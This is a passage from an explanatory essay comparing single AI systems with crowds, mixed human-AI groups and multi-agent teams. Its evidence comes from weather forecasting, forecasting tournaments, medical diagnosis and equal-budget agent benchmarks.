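where x stands for the temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at every grid point. To look further ahead, the model takes its own prediction as the next input, and 40 such steps make a ten-day forecast. Errors can build up along the way, so a second stage trained it on chains of its own predictions, up to 72 hours long. The targets in this stage were ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022.

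Training took about three days on a supercomputer. The finished model makes a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU).

AIFS starts from the same analysis as the physical model. When it went into operation in February 2025, ECMWF (2025) said it used about a thousandth of the energy the physical model uses to make a forecast. That figure excludes the satellites and the assimilation, which both models need. If assimilation and simulation used equal amounts of energy, for example, cutting the simulation's energy use to a thousandth would save just under half of the total.

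### Results against the physical model

Moldovan and colleagues tested AIFS on every day of 2023, a year outside its training data. AIFS had a 12-to-24-hour lead over the physical model when predicting temperature and large-scale pressure patterns over the Northern Hemisphere three to ten days ahead. This means its six-day forecast was about as good as the physical model's at five to five and a half days.

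The learned model was also better at predicting days with 1 to 10 mm of rain, but it forecast too few days with more than 10 mm, and the physical model scored better on those. Two likely reasons are the learned model's coarser grid and the error measure used to train it. If 40 mm will fall in one of two valleys, each equally likely, forecasting 20 mm in both gives a total squared error of 800, whereas forecasting all 40 mm in one valley gives 1,600 on average. A model trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to smooth out extremes.

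The ensemble version of AIFS, in operation since July 2025, was trained with a measure that rewards a realistic spread of outcomes. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) compares it with the physical ensemble over the twelve months to the end of February 2025. Its upper-air forecasts were up to 25% better, and it predicted temperature near the ground better at every range up to 15 days. It was worse at predicting wind speed near the ground and conditions very high in the atmosphere.

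The more accurate ensemble varied by event. Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on the southern Alps in April 2025. The physical ensemble and AIFS both gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the peak, AIFS by more. Two weeks later, AIFS forecast the temperatures of a French heatwave more accurately than the physical ensemble, which underestimated them even a day ahead.

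ECMWF built both systems and produced all of these figures. In an outside comparison limited to wind speed, Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, checked both systems' forecasts against readings from 9,246 stations between July and November 2025. The physical ensemble was clearly better at every range from one to fifteen days. The gap narrowed after statistical correction of each system's habitual errors, and the remaining difference was significant mostly at short ranges. Lang and Magnusson had also found the learned model weaker on wind.

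The second version of AIFS, which ECMWF (2026) launched on 12 May 2026, added forecasts of waves and snow cover. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that learned wave forecasts had about 10% less error in wave height than ECMWF's operational wave system, a gain of roughly one day in lead time. For two to six weeks ahead, the experimental model in *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) estimated probabilities as well as the physical model while using about 200 times less energy per forecast. That saving could make ensembles of around 1,000 members practical.

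The American weather agency NOAA also runs AI models. One of them uses 0.3% of the computing that its physical counterpart needs for a 16-day forecast, according to Jacobs in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*. NOAA presents its AI models as a supplement to the physical ones, and one of its systems combines the two. Using both makes sense if the two kinds of model tend to make different errors, as they did over the Alps and France.

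dpa-AFX's *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts* (2026) reports that, by Google's own results, its latest model beat leading AI models and both agencies' traditional systems on temperature, wind speed and humidity. The model makes hourly forecasts at a resolution of up to 5 km, according to the report. If outside tests confirm these results, coarse grids will no longer be much of an argument against learned models.

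### What AIFS still needs from the physical model

The physical model, IFS, makes the short-range forecast that assimilation corrects, so it helps produce every analysis from which AIFS starts. It also helped produce AIFS's training data. A change to IFS can therefore make the learned model's forecasts worse. In 2026 ECMWF revised how IFS handles sea ice and links the ocean to the atmosphere, which changed the characteristics of its analyses. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* describes changes to AIFS's training that were meant to limit the effect on its forecasts. ECMWF had to upgrade both systems at the same time, after training the AIFS ensemble further on experimental data from the new version of IFS.

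More training data also accounted for most of the latest gain in AIFS's upper-air forecasts. When Moldovan and colleagues retrained the revised model on the older, smaller dataset, it was about as accurate as the previous version by their main measure. Daryl Kleist of NOAA similarly attributes much of the skill of the agency's AI models to training on analyses, which came mainly from the older physical systems.

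AIFS outperforms the physical model at this task, but the physical model helped to train it and still supplies the starting point for its forecasts. ECMWF therefore could not save money by switching off the physical system unless something else took over the assimilation.

### Forecasting straight from observations

*End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, by Allen, Markou and colleagues (Nature, 2025), describes Aardvark Weather, a system designed to replace the assimilation too. Its first part turns raw observations into an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, the second steps that estimate forward one day at a time, and the third produces forecasts for particular weather stations. A full forecast takes about one second on four GPUs, while ECMWF's assimilation and simulation take about 1,000 node-hours (a node is one of the linked computers in a supercomputer).

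Allen and colleagues tested Aardvark on weather from 2018, which they had kept out of the training data. It matched or beat NOAA's physical model at most forecast ranges on seven of eight headline variables, and came close to ECMWF's physical model on most of them. They also compared its forecasts for stations in the mainland United States with those of an American system that includes input from human forecasters. Aardvark matched that system on temperature and clearly beat it on wind speed.

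Aardvark did this with about 8% of the observations available to conventional systems, which suggests that better computation can make up for some missing measurements. But Aardvark had learned how instrument readings relate to the state of the atmosphere from ERA5, which was produced with a physical model and a much larger set of observations. The 8% therefore covers only what Aardvark needs on the day of the forecast. Aardvark's grid was also coarse, with points 1.5 degrees apart, or about 170 km at the equator.

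ECMWF has gone further and removed reanalysis from the training. Its model GraphDOP learns only from past observations and predicts future ones, such as the temperature a station will report or the radiation a satellite will detect. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphDOP with the physical model at the same resolution for June 2022. GraphDOP's near-surface temperature forecasts began with a typical error of 1.8°C, against 2.4°C for the physical model, and remained more accurate until day four. Its near-surface wind forecasts were more accurate for all ten days. In the upper air outside the tropics, the two models were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, and then the physical model was better.

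The test covered one summer month, and GraphDOP made larger errors in winter. It had also trained on the same kind of station reports that the researchers used to evaluate it, which may have helped it near the ground. Even so, a model can evidently learn much about how the atmosphere behaves without copying a physical simulation.

By November 2026 ECMWF was running two observation-only models every day. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes how the models process the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour windows and then produce a forecast. They use neither an analysis nor a reanalysis. The main part of the conventional forecasting chain they still rely on is the system that collects and prepares observations for 4D-Var. They must also handle late, faulty or missing readings.

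### When observations are missing

Allen and colleagues measured how much each data source contributes. They removed one source at a time, retrained the part of Aardvark that estimates the present state, and compared its error with the full version's. The table gives the increase in error.

| Quantity | No stations, ships or balloons | No sounders on low-orbit satellites | No satellites at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
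| Pressure pattern about 5.5 km up | 64% | 121% | 278% |
| Pressure at sea level | 85% | 42% | 124% |
| Temperature near the ground | 8% | 35% | 76% |
| Eastward wind near the ground | 10% | 27% | 91% |

Aardvark, a learned weather model, predicted sea-level pressure less accurately without data from its few ships, stations and balloons than without data from all its sounders, instruments that measure radiation from different depths of the atmosphere. The number of readings is therefore a poor guide to their value.

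These are errors in the starting state, and they grow as the forecast runs. As a rough illustration, if they doubled every two days, an error 3.78 times as large, as in the top right of the table, would be nearly two doublings ahead, and the forecast would become useless almost four days sooner. Retraining also let Aardvark adapt to each loss, which it could not do in a sudden failure.

Conventional forecasting provides some evidence too. Airliners report wind and temperature as they fly, so when the pandemic grounded flights in 2020, ECMWF warned that forecasts could suffer. In an earlier experiment, removing all aircraft reports had made ECMWF's short-range forecasts at cruising height up to 15% worse.

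Cloud forecasts also benefit from data beyond the satellite images themselves. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) tested a learned model that predicts satellite images of cloud over the next few hours. Adding weather data from ERA5 improved the forecasts at every range. The benefit was larger near the western edge of the image, where weather generally flows in from outside and the version without ERA5 had no data on it before it arrived. Even with ERA5, the model became less accurate than a physical model after about six hours.

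Better reasoning can fill a gap in the observations only if something measured is connected to what is missing. Two states of the atmosphere could give identical readings on every instrument but differ over a stretch of ocean with no instruments. Any forecasting system, however intelligent, would receive the same input in both cases and so make the same forecast. If one state leads to 10°C in Lisbon next week and the other to 20°C, the forecast must be wrong in at least one case. If they are equally likely, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is 15°C, which is five degrees out either way. A superintelligence could work out where a weather balloon would be most informative, but it could not improve the forecast until someone launched the balloon and supplied the new reading.

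Weather forecasting supports only part of the claim that a network will exceed a single AI. A model small enough to run on one GPU can replace a simulation that needs a supercomputer, and newer models are beginning to replace data assimilation as well, but none of them replaces the observations. Without today's readings, AIFS could predict little more than the usual weather for the time of year.

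The comparison is also less of a contest between a machine and a crowd than it may appear, because the physical model was already one program at one centre. AIFS mostly replaced one central computation with another that needs less computing power. If anything, this could spread the computing out, because weather services without a supercomputer could run and adapt a model themselves. When Allen and colleagues tuned Aardvark for particular regions, its one-day temperature errors fell by 6% in West Africa and the Pacific.

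AIFS and Aardvark are also specialized. The ensemble version of AIFS has 229 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a leading language model, and it cannot answer a question about law or write a program. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether general ability will belong to one system or to many. A general AI could run AIFS as a tool to make a forecast, and it would need data from the same satellites, ships and balloons.

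## Forecasting and medical diagnosis: crowds, models and mixed groups

People who forecast elections, prices or wars start mostly from news reports, official statistics and one another's estimates, whereas weather models start from instrument readings. The internet supplies data for both, but here its users also compete with single AI systems at the reasoning. Crowds, single AI systems and mixtures of the two have answered the same forecasting questions and diagnosed the same medical cases, and the answers can be checked. By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human ones. In diagnosis, mixed groups of doctors and models did best in a large study of older models, but doctors may add much less to newer ones.

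### Combining and scoring forecasts

The simplest way to combine a crowd's probabilities is to take the average or median. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events, uses a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Prediction markets combine opinions through trade. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens trades at 70 cents, the price implies a chance of about 70%.

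The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose three people forecast the same event:

| | Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 60% | 0.160 | 0.360 |
| Ben | 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| Chloe | 95% | 0.003 | 0.903 |
| Average of the three scores | | 0.084 | 0.584 |
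| Score of the average forecast | 75% | 0.063 | 0.563 |

The crowd's forecast beats the average member by about 0.022 whatever happens, and this is no accident. With p̄ as the average forecast,

(p̄ − o)² = average of (p_i − o)² − average of (p_i − p̄)².

The last term measures how much the members disagree, so a crowd that disagrees always does better than its average member, though not always better than its best member. Chloe scores best if the event happens and Ana scores best if it doesn't, but over a hundred questions neither is likely to be on the right side every time.

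Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, while someone who says 90% and is right nine times in ten averages 0.09. Claiming certainty on the same questions would raise that average to 0.10, so exaggerating confidence worsens the score.

Averaging forecasts can lose information that is spread across several people. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who knew all three would say 93%, but the average is still 70%. If all three had read the same newspaper article, 70% would be correct. The three probabilities are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only those probabilities must give the same answer. This is one reason forecasters who explain their evidence to each other can do better than a simple average.

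### Expert forecasters against AI systems

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen and which would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are "dataset" questions about published series such as share prices, and the other half are "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events.

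At the start of 2026, superforecasters still led AI by 0.017 Brier points. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, projected that AI would catch up in November, but it did so in about July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. Cassi's system also ranked above that median on market questions, the first named AI to do so. On dataset questions, where looking up lots of data helps, 17 AI entries were ahead in early results.

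The median public forecast had fallen behind well before this, dropping from second when ForecastBench began in 2024 to 22nd by October 2025.

The human forecasts in this comparison, though, date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered once. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that they worked largely alone, while superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers, and that teams have been more accurate than individuals in its trials. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, but the objection is fair. Because the human score is the median of 39 forecasts, AI has matched a small crowd of experts, but not one whose members discussed the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

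Metaculus has more recent results. In its FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten Pro Forecasters, whom it chooses for their records, answers some of the same questions as the competing bots. The Pros' answers stay hidden from the bots. Metaculus takes the median within each team for yes-or-no questions and scores the bots by

100 × ln(b/r),

where b is the probability the bot team gave to what actually happened and r is the Pros' probability. A negative score means the Pros did better. The seasonal scores below come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column converts each one into an equivalent for a single yes-or-no question.

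| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability if the Pros gave 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Progress has been much faster than Metaculus expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would overtake its ordinary community by April 2026 and the Pros only by mid-2027. But that projection was for single models with a standard prompt, not teams of the best bots.

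Individual Pros still did better than individual bots, and four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer season. Since the two teams were about equal, pooling probably helped the bots more. The Pros can read and discuss one another's forecasts, so each Pro's forecast may already include much of what pooling would add.

Large teams of bots were less accurate than small ones. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. In the spring season, the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. A median gives weak and strong bots equal weight, and bots built on the same few models tend to make the same mistakes.

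### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots and offers $5,000 in prizes. A season lasts about four months, with new questions each week (Metaculus, 2026). The summer 2026 questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Entrants can keep revising their forecasts, and they earn the most points by being closest to the true answer for longest.

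In spring 2026 an AI from the start-up Preseen came third. Partway through the summer season, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won that season on 5 September, with other AIs second and fifth, but does not give the final margin.

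Luck could easily decide the order of the leading entrants in a single season. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and a four-month contest is weak evidence about forecasts several years ahead. Still, the presence of three AIs in the top five is hard to dismiss as luck, especially alongside the ForecastBench and FutureEval results.

Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. It is not clear from public accounts of the win whether his bot uses one model or several, so the Cup result does not show whether a single model or a group of models forecasts better.

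Two ForecastBench entries are more informative because their makers described them. xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 a search tool and a way to run code, and averaged eight of its forecasts. Cassi's program split each question into smaller ones, searched for recent information, collected forecasts from two OpenAI models, and had another model review the reasoning. Bastani and colleagues report that the two systems tied for second place behind the superforecasters, so one model with good tools had matched a more elaborate combination. By July Cassi was ahead of xAI, but neither differed significantly from the superforecasters.

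Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimated in November 2026 that ordinary models were about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If that is right, the programs built around models are worth having, but better models can forecast as well without them about six months later.

The difference in cost is much larger than any difference in accuracy. Hindustan Times reports that a superforecaster team can charge over $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Human teams are therefore impractical for someone with a thousand questions.

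AI forecasters have not matched people on every kind of question. A conditional question asks how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Researchers at the institute thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

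### News, prices and other people's estimates

On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their answers are due, so a system could score well by copying the crowd. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, calculates how much seeing that price helps a forecaster's score. It uses the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

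ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than guessing, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so these models made the crowd's estimate worse. They had no tools for searching the news. Many of the 527 entries tested did, but 442 of the 527 scored significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

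Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest, at 76.6 and 75.6. Others had singled out both before this analysis, so testing them separately is reasonable, and in those tests each did significantly better than the price. The superforecasters had seen the price too, and some mentioned it in their explanations. On their 57 settled market questions, their Brier score was 0.083, against 0.100 for the market.

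This is some evidence that experts, and at least one AI system, can add information beyond the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint by Vaticinus Research, is less favourable to AI. It reports that across 25 ForecastBench rounds the leading models added close to nothing to the market price, and newer models added no more than older ones. The superforecasters added at least ten times as much, but only one round had published human forecasts to compare. The comparison also concerns language models in general more than the best systems built around them.

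Cassi's developers use the crowd deliberately. If their system's forecast differs a lot from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the 0.017 gap between AI and the superforecasters at the time. Good Judgment cites a case in which GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. It also describes a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which the AI only matched the market and, according to its written explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers.

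The strongest evidence on the other side is trading profits, because a trader can only profit consistently by disagreeing with the market price and being right. FutureSearch's AI earned a 6% return on $100,000 in the prediction market Kalshi from June to September. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and with so many traders, a few will have spectacular returns by luck.

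If AI systems have information that the market price doesn't reflect, their trades move the price, and the network improves by including them. Copying the price makes the network worse, because a price is informative only while some traders collect their own evidence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this problem in 1980. If most forecasters, human or machine, only adjusted the latest price, they would all repeat its mistakes, and combining their forecasts would be little better than using one.

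It is harder for an AI to forecast without news than without prices. Preseen's AI answered one Cup question by reading Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board, and another by following Vatican newsletters. Few human forecasters would have done either, and Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, describes this capacity for research as AI's main advantage. But as in weather forecasting, the AI still depended on people to record the facts, such as the officials who counted the Ethiopian votes and published the results.

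### Doctors and models on the same cases

In 2025, Zöller, Berger and colleagues published the largest comparison of human, AI and mixed groups in medical diagnosis in PNAS. They used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians and medical students solve teaching cases. Physicians had made 40,762 diagnoses of these cases, each a ranked list of possible diseases. The researchers generated lists for the same cases with five language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral.

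Software then matched different names for the same disease and combined the lists. A diagnosis earned one point for each list that ranked it first, half a point for each that ranked it second, a third of a point for each that ranked it third, and so on. Suppose a patient has chest pain. One doctor ranks a heart attack first, another ranks pneumonia first, and a model ranks inflammation around the heart first, but all three rank a blood clot in the lung second. The clot gets 1.5 points and each of the other diagnoses gets 1, so the group's answer is one that no member ranked first.

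Among both physicians and models, groups did better than individuals. The model groups outperformed 85% of the physicians on average. Groups that mixed physicians and models were the most accurate, across medical specialties and levels of experience. Adding one model to a group of physicians improved its answers, and so did adding physicians to a group of models.

Zöller and colleagues attribute this to people and models making different errors. Physicians often knew the diagnosis when the models missed it. These differences help even more when a question has many possible answers. Suppose two members are each right 60% of the time, independently. On a yes-or-no question, they agree on the right answer 36% of the time and on the wrong one 16% of the time, so they are right in 69% of the cases where they agree. If a wrong answer could be any of 20 equally likely diseases, they agree on a wrong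 one only 0.8% of the time and are right in 98% of the cases where they agree.

Part of the gain comes from variety among the models and does not require people. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) tested four models on 200 cases from the same platform. Single models were right 59% of the time on average, and combinations of three were right about 75% of the time. The single-model average includes some weak models, so someone who could already identify the best one would have gained less from combining them.

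The written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work, because someone had already examined the patient, ordered tests and decided which facts to include. A model that diagnoses from them relies on this work, as a forecasting bot relies on reporters.

### When a person makes the AI worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of earlier experiments, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small difference.

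Combining people with an AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time and an AI 73% of the time, but together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and an AI with 73%. Together they reached only 69%, because people overruled the AI when they should have trusted it. Combinations also did better at creating things, such as text and images, than at making decisions, though few of the experiments involved creation.

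The two findings are compatible because the groups worked differently. In most of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, one person saw the AI's suggestion and then decided. In Zöller and colleagues' study, the physicians never saw the models' answers, and a formula combined the physicians' and models' independent lists. No one had to decide when to trust the AI, a decision people often get wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also argues for combining independent human and AI judgments rather than giving people the AI's advice.

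When a person has the last word, the final accuracy is the AI's own accuracy, plus the errors the person corrects, minus the right answers the person spoils. Suppose a doctor corrects 40% of an AI's errors and wrongly overrules 5% of its correct answers. The results per 100 cases depend on how good the AI is:

| AI right on its own | Errors the doctor corrects | Right answers the doctor spoils | Right in the end |
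| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 12 | 3.5 | 78.5 |
| 90 | 4 | 4.5 | 89.5 |
| 97 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 93.3 |

The doctor is equally skilled in every row, but the doctor's changes lower overall accuracy once the AI is right more than about 89% of the time, because a better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers that the doctor can mistakenly change.

Goh and colleagues tested the diagnostic reasoning of 50 American physicians in a 2024 trial. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The trial used only a few cases, and the physicians had no special training in using the model.

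### Whether people still add accuracy

Newer clinical studies mostly measure whether AI helps doctors, which is easier to show than whether doctors help the AI. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) sorted cases by how common the disease was. The AI helped most with the rarest diseases, on which physicians' unaided accuracy was lowest and varied widely. With the AI, their accuracy on these diseases ranged from 46.7% to 50%. A plausible reason for the narrow range is that physicians largely adopted the AI's answers on diseases they had rarely or never seen. If so, the AI raised their accuracy to its own level without gaining much from their input.

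*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) uses seven studies that are better suited to counting corrections and spoiled answers. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis alone, then saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. In one study, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of growths in the bowel with a real AI tool. In another, 21 medical professionals read 20 heart traces with a simulated AI. The analysis was not a controlled experiment, and results from a simulated AI show how people respond to advice but not how much they could add to a current model.

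A mixed group can also decide without letting any one member overrule the others. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a person and an AI judge a case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. On yes-or-no questions this gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but often needs only one person. If the first person and the AI are each right 80% of the time, independently, 32% of cases need the second person.

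With an AI that is right 97% of the time and doctors who are still right 80% of the time, the same procedure would be right only 95% of the time, worse than the AI alone. Counting votes by reliability would fix this. The best weight for an independent voter who is right with probability p is

ln[p/(1 − p)],

which is 3.48 for the AI and 1.39 for each doctor. Two doctors together weigh 2.77 and should never overrule the AI, but three who agree weigh 4.16 and should. Allowing three doctors to do so would raise accuracy from 97% to about 97.8%. That is a real gain, since it removes a quarter of the AI's errors, and it takes less time than it may seem if the doctors judge the case one after another. The first doctor agrees with the AI in about 78% of cases, which settles the matter, and only about 6% of cases need all three. Even so, every case takes at least one doctor's time, which a hospital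 might pay for before major surgery but not for every rash.

Forecasting is different because neither side is far ahead. If the Pros and the bots each had a Brier score of 0.10 and their forecasts always differed by 20 percentage points, averaging the two would lower the score to 0.09. If the forecasts differed by only 5 points, the gain would be less than 0.001. How much people still add therefore depends on how far their forecasts differ from the bots', and that difference may be shrinking. Hindustan Times quotes a forecaster at the start-up Mantic who treats the firm's AI as another professional helping him improve. Many of the best human forecasters now do their research with AI, which probably makes each of them more accurate but also makes their errors more like the bots'.

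## Teams of AI agents against one agent at equal budgets

AI agents on the same team can be even more alike than forecasters who consult the same bot, because developers often build them all from one model. But the patchwork hypothesis requires teams to do things that no member can do alone. In equal-budget tests, teams have clearly beaten single agents on some work that splits into parallel parts, but they have tied or lost on most other work.

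### Five arrangements

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, Nature Machine Intelligence, 2026) reports the most comprehensive of these tests, a comparison of a single agent with four kinds of small team. In the table, a turn is one step of reasoning and response, and the figures are averages over all the tasks.

| Arrangement | How it works | Tasks solved | Turns per task |
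| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single | One agent does everything and keeps a record of it all | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Agents work in parallel without messages, and a program joins their outputs without checking them | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns the parts, reviews the results and combines them | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Decentralised | Every agent reads the others' messages, and they debate until they agree | 47.7% | 26.1 |
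| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the work, but agents can also message one another | 45.2% | 44.3 |

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) first released the study as a preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, and later revised it. The first version covered 180 configurations, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each tested in all five arrangements on four benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). They then added two benchmarks, with eight models each because Anthropic had withdrawn one, which brought the total to 260. In every benchmark the agent has to act, see what happens and adjust.

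All the arrangements had the same instructions and tools. To equalise the budgets, Kim and colleagues gave each team member fewer steps than the single agent, and the systems used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. However, the budgets still seem to have been unequal. Kim and colleagues report that the single agent had about three times as many successes per token as centralised teams. Since the two succeeded almost equally often, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens by that count, perhaps because every member has to read instructions and messages. The extra tokens may have helped the teams, so a team's loss to the single agent is stronger evidence than a team's gain over it.

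### Where teams gained and lost

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +81%, centralised | +57%, independent |
| Research on the web (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9%, decentralised | −35%, independent |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39%, hybrid | −70%, independent |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | +6%, decentralised | −11%, independent |
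| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2%, hybrid | −15%, independent |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +2%, independent | −19%, centralised |

The team figures are percentage changes from the single agent's score. The 81% gain in financial analysis, for example, is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28 percentage points. Across all six benchmarks, the gains and losses average −0.3%.

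The first four rows come from the original 180 configurations. They include the two most quoted results, the 81% gain and the 39–70% losses on sequential planning. Both figures are still in the revised preprint, but the published article's abstract omits them and mostly describes a threshold for when teams stop helping.

In financial analysis, a single agent searched the news and then the company filings, and covered too little. In a centralised team, one agent handled news and regulation, another handled filings and a third handled the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. This setup closely resembles the financial report that Tomašev and colleagues used to illustrate a patchwork AGI, except that here the single agent had all the tools.

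Agents working in parallel achieved most of the gain without cooperating. Independent teams, whose members exchange no messages, improved on the single agent by 57%, about 70% of what the centralised teams gained. Kim and colleagues did not test whether one agent making several separate attempts would have gained as much.

Minecraft is the opposite case. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third crafted the wall. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful. Kim and colleagues rated the finance and Minecraft benchmarks almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is that each step in Minecraft depends on the one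 before.

### What coordination costs

A single agent can see everything it has read and done. Members of a team see only the parts of each other's work that are put into messages, and writing and reading those messages uses up the budget. A budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens would give a single agent about 670 tokens per turn over 7.2 turns, but a hybrid team only about 110 per turn over 44.3 turns.

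The number of turns also grows faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

where n is the number of agents. It gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. Their own tests of larger teams do not fully agree. Teams built on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while centralised teams built on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five.

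Coordination also has benefits, because an orchestrator that sees all the results can notice what one agent forgot. Centralised teams left out needed information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents. But hybrid teams had the most trouble coordinating. In 12.4% of cases, their members misread messages, took on conflicting tasks or worked from different versions of the facts.

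Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times as often as the single agent, which failed on 53.4%. Centralised teams failed about as often as the single agent. The best-known figures on errors are much higher and are easy to misread as failure rates. Kim and Liu (2026), who summarised the first preprint for Google Research in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, wrote that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, from records of the agents' work, of how much extra work coordination failures caused.

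Pairs of agents have also done poorly at programming, which companies often divide among people. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. She blames poor social skills rather than poor coding. If she is right, better training in teamwork could reduce the loss.

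### The 45% threshold

According to Kim and colleagues, adding agents is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds often enough, and the revised preprint puts this point at about 45% of tasks. The number comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results that relates success to the model, the task and the arrangement. In that formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236z,

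where z is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at z = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%.

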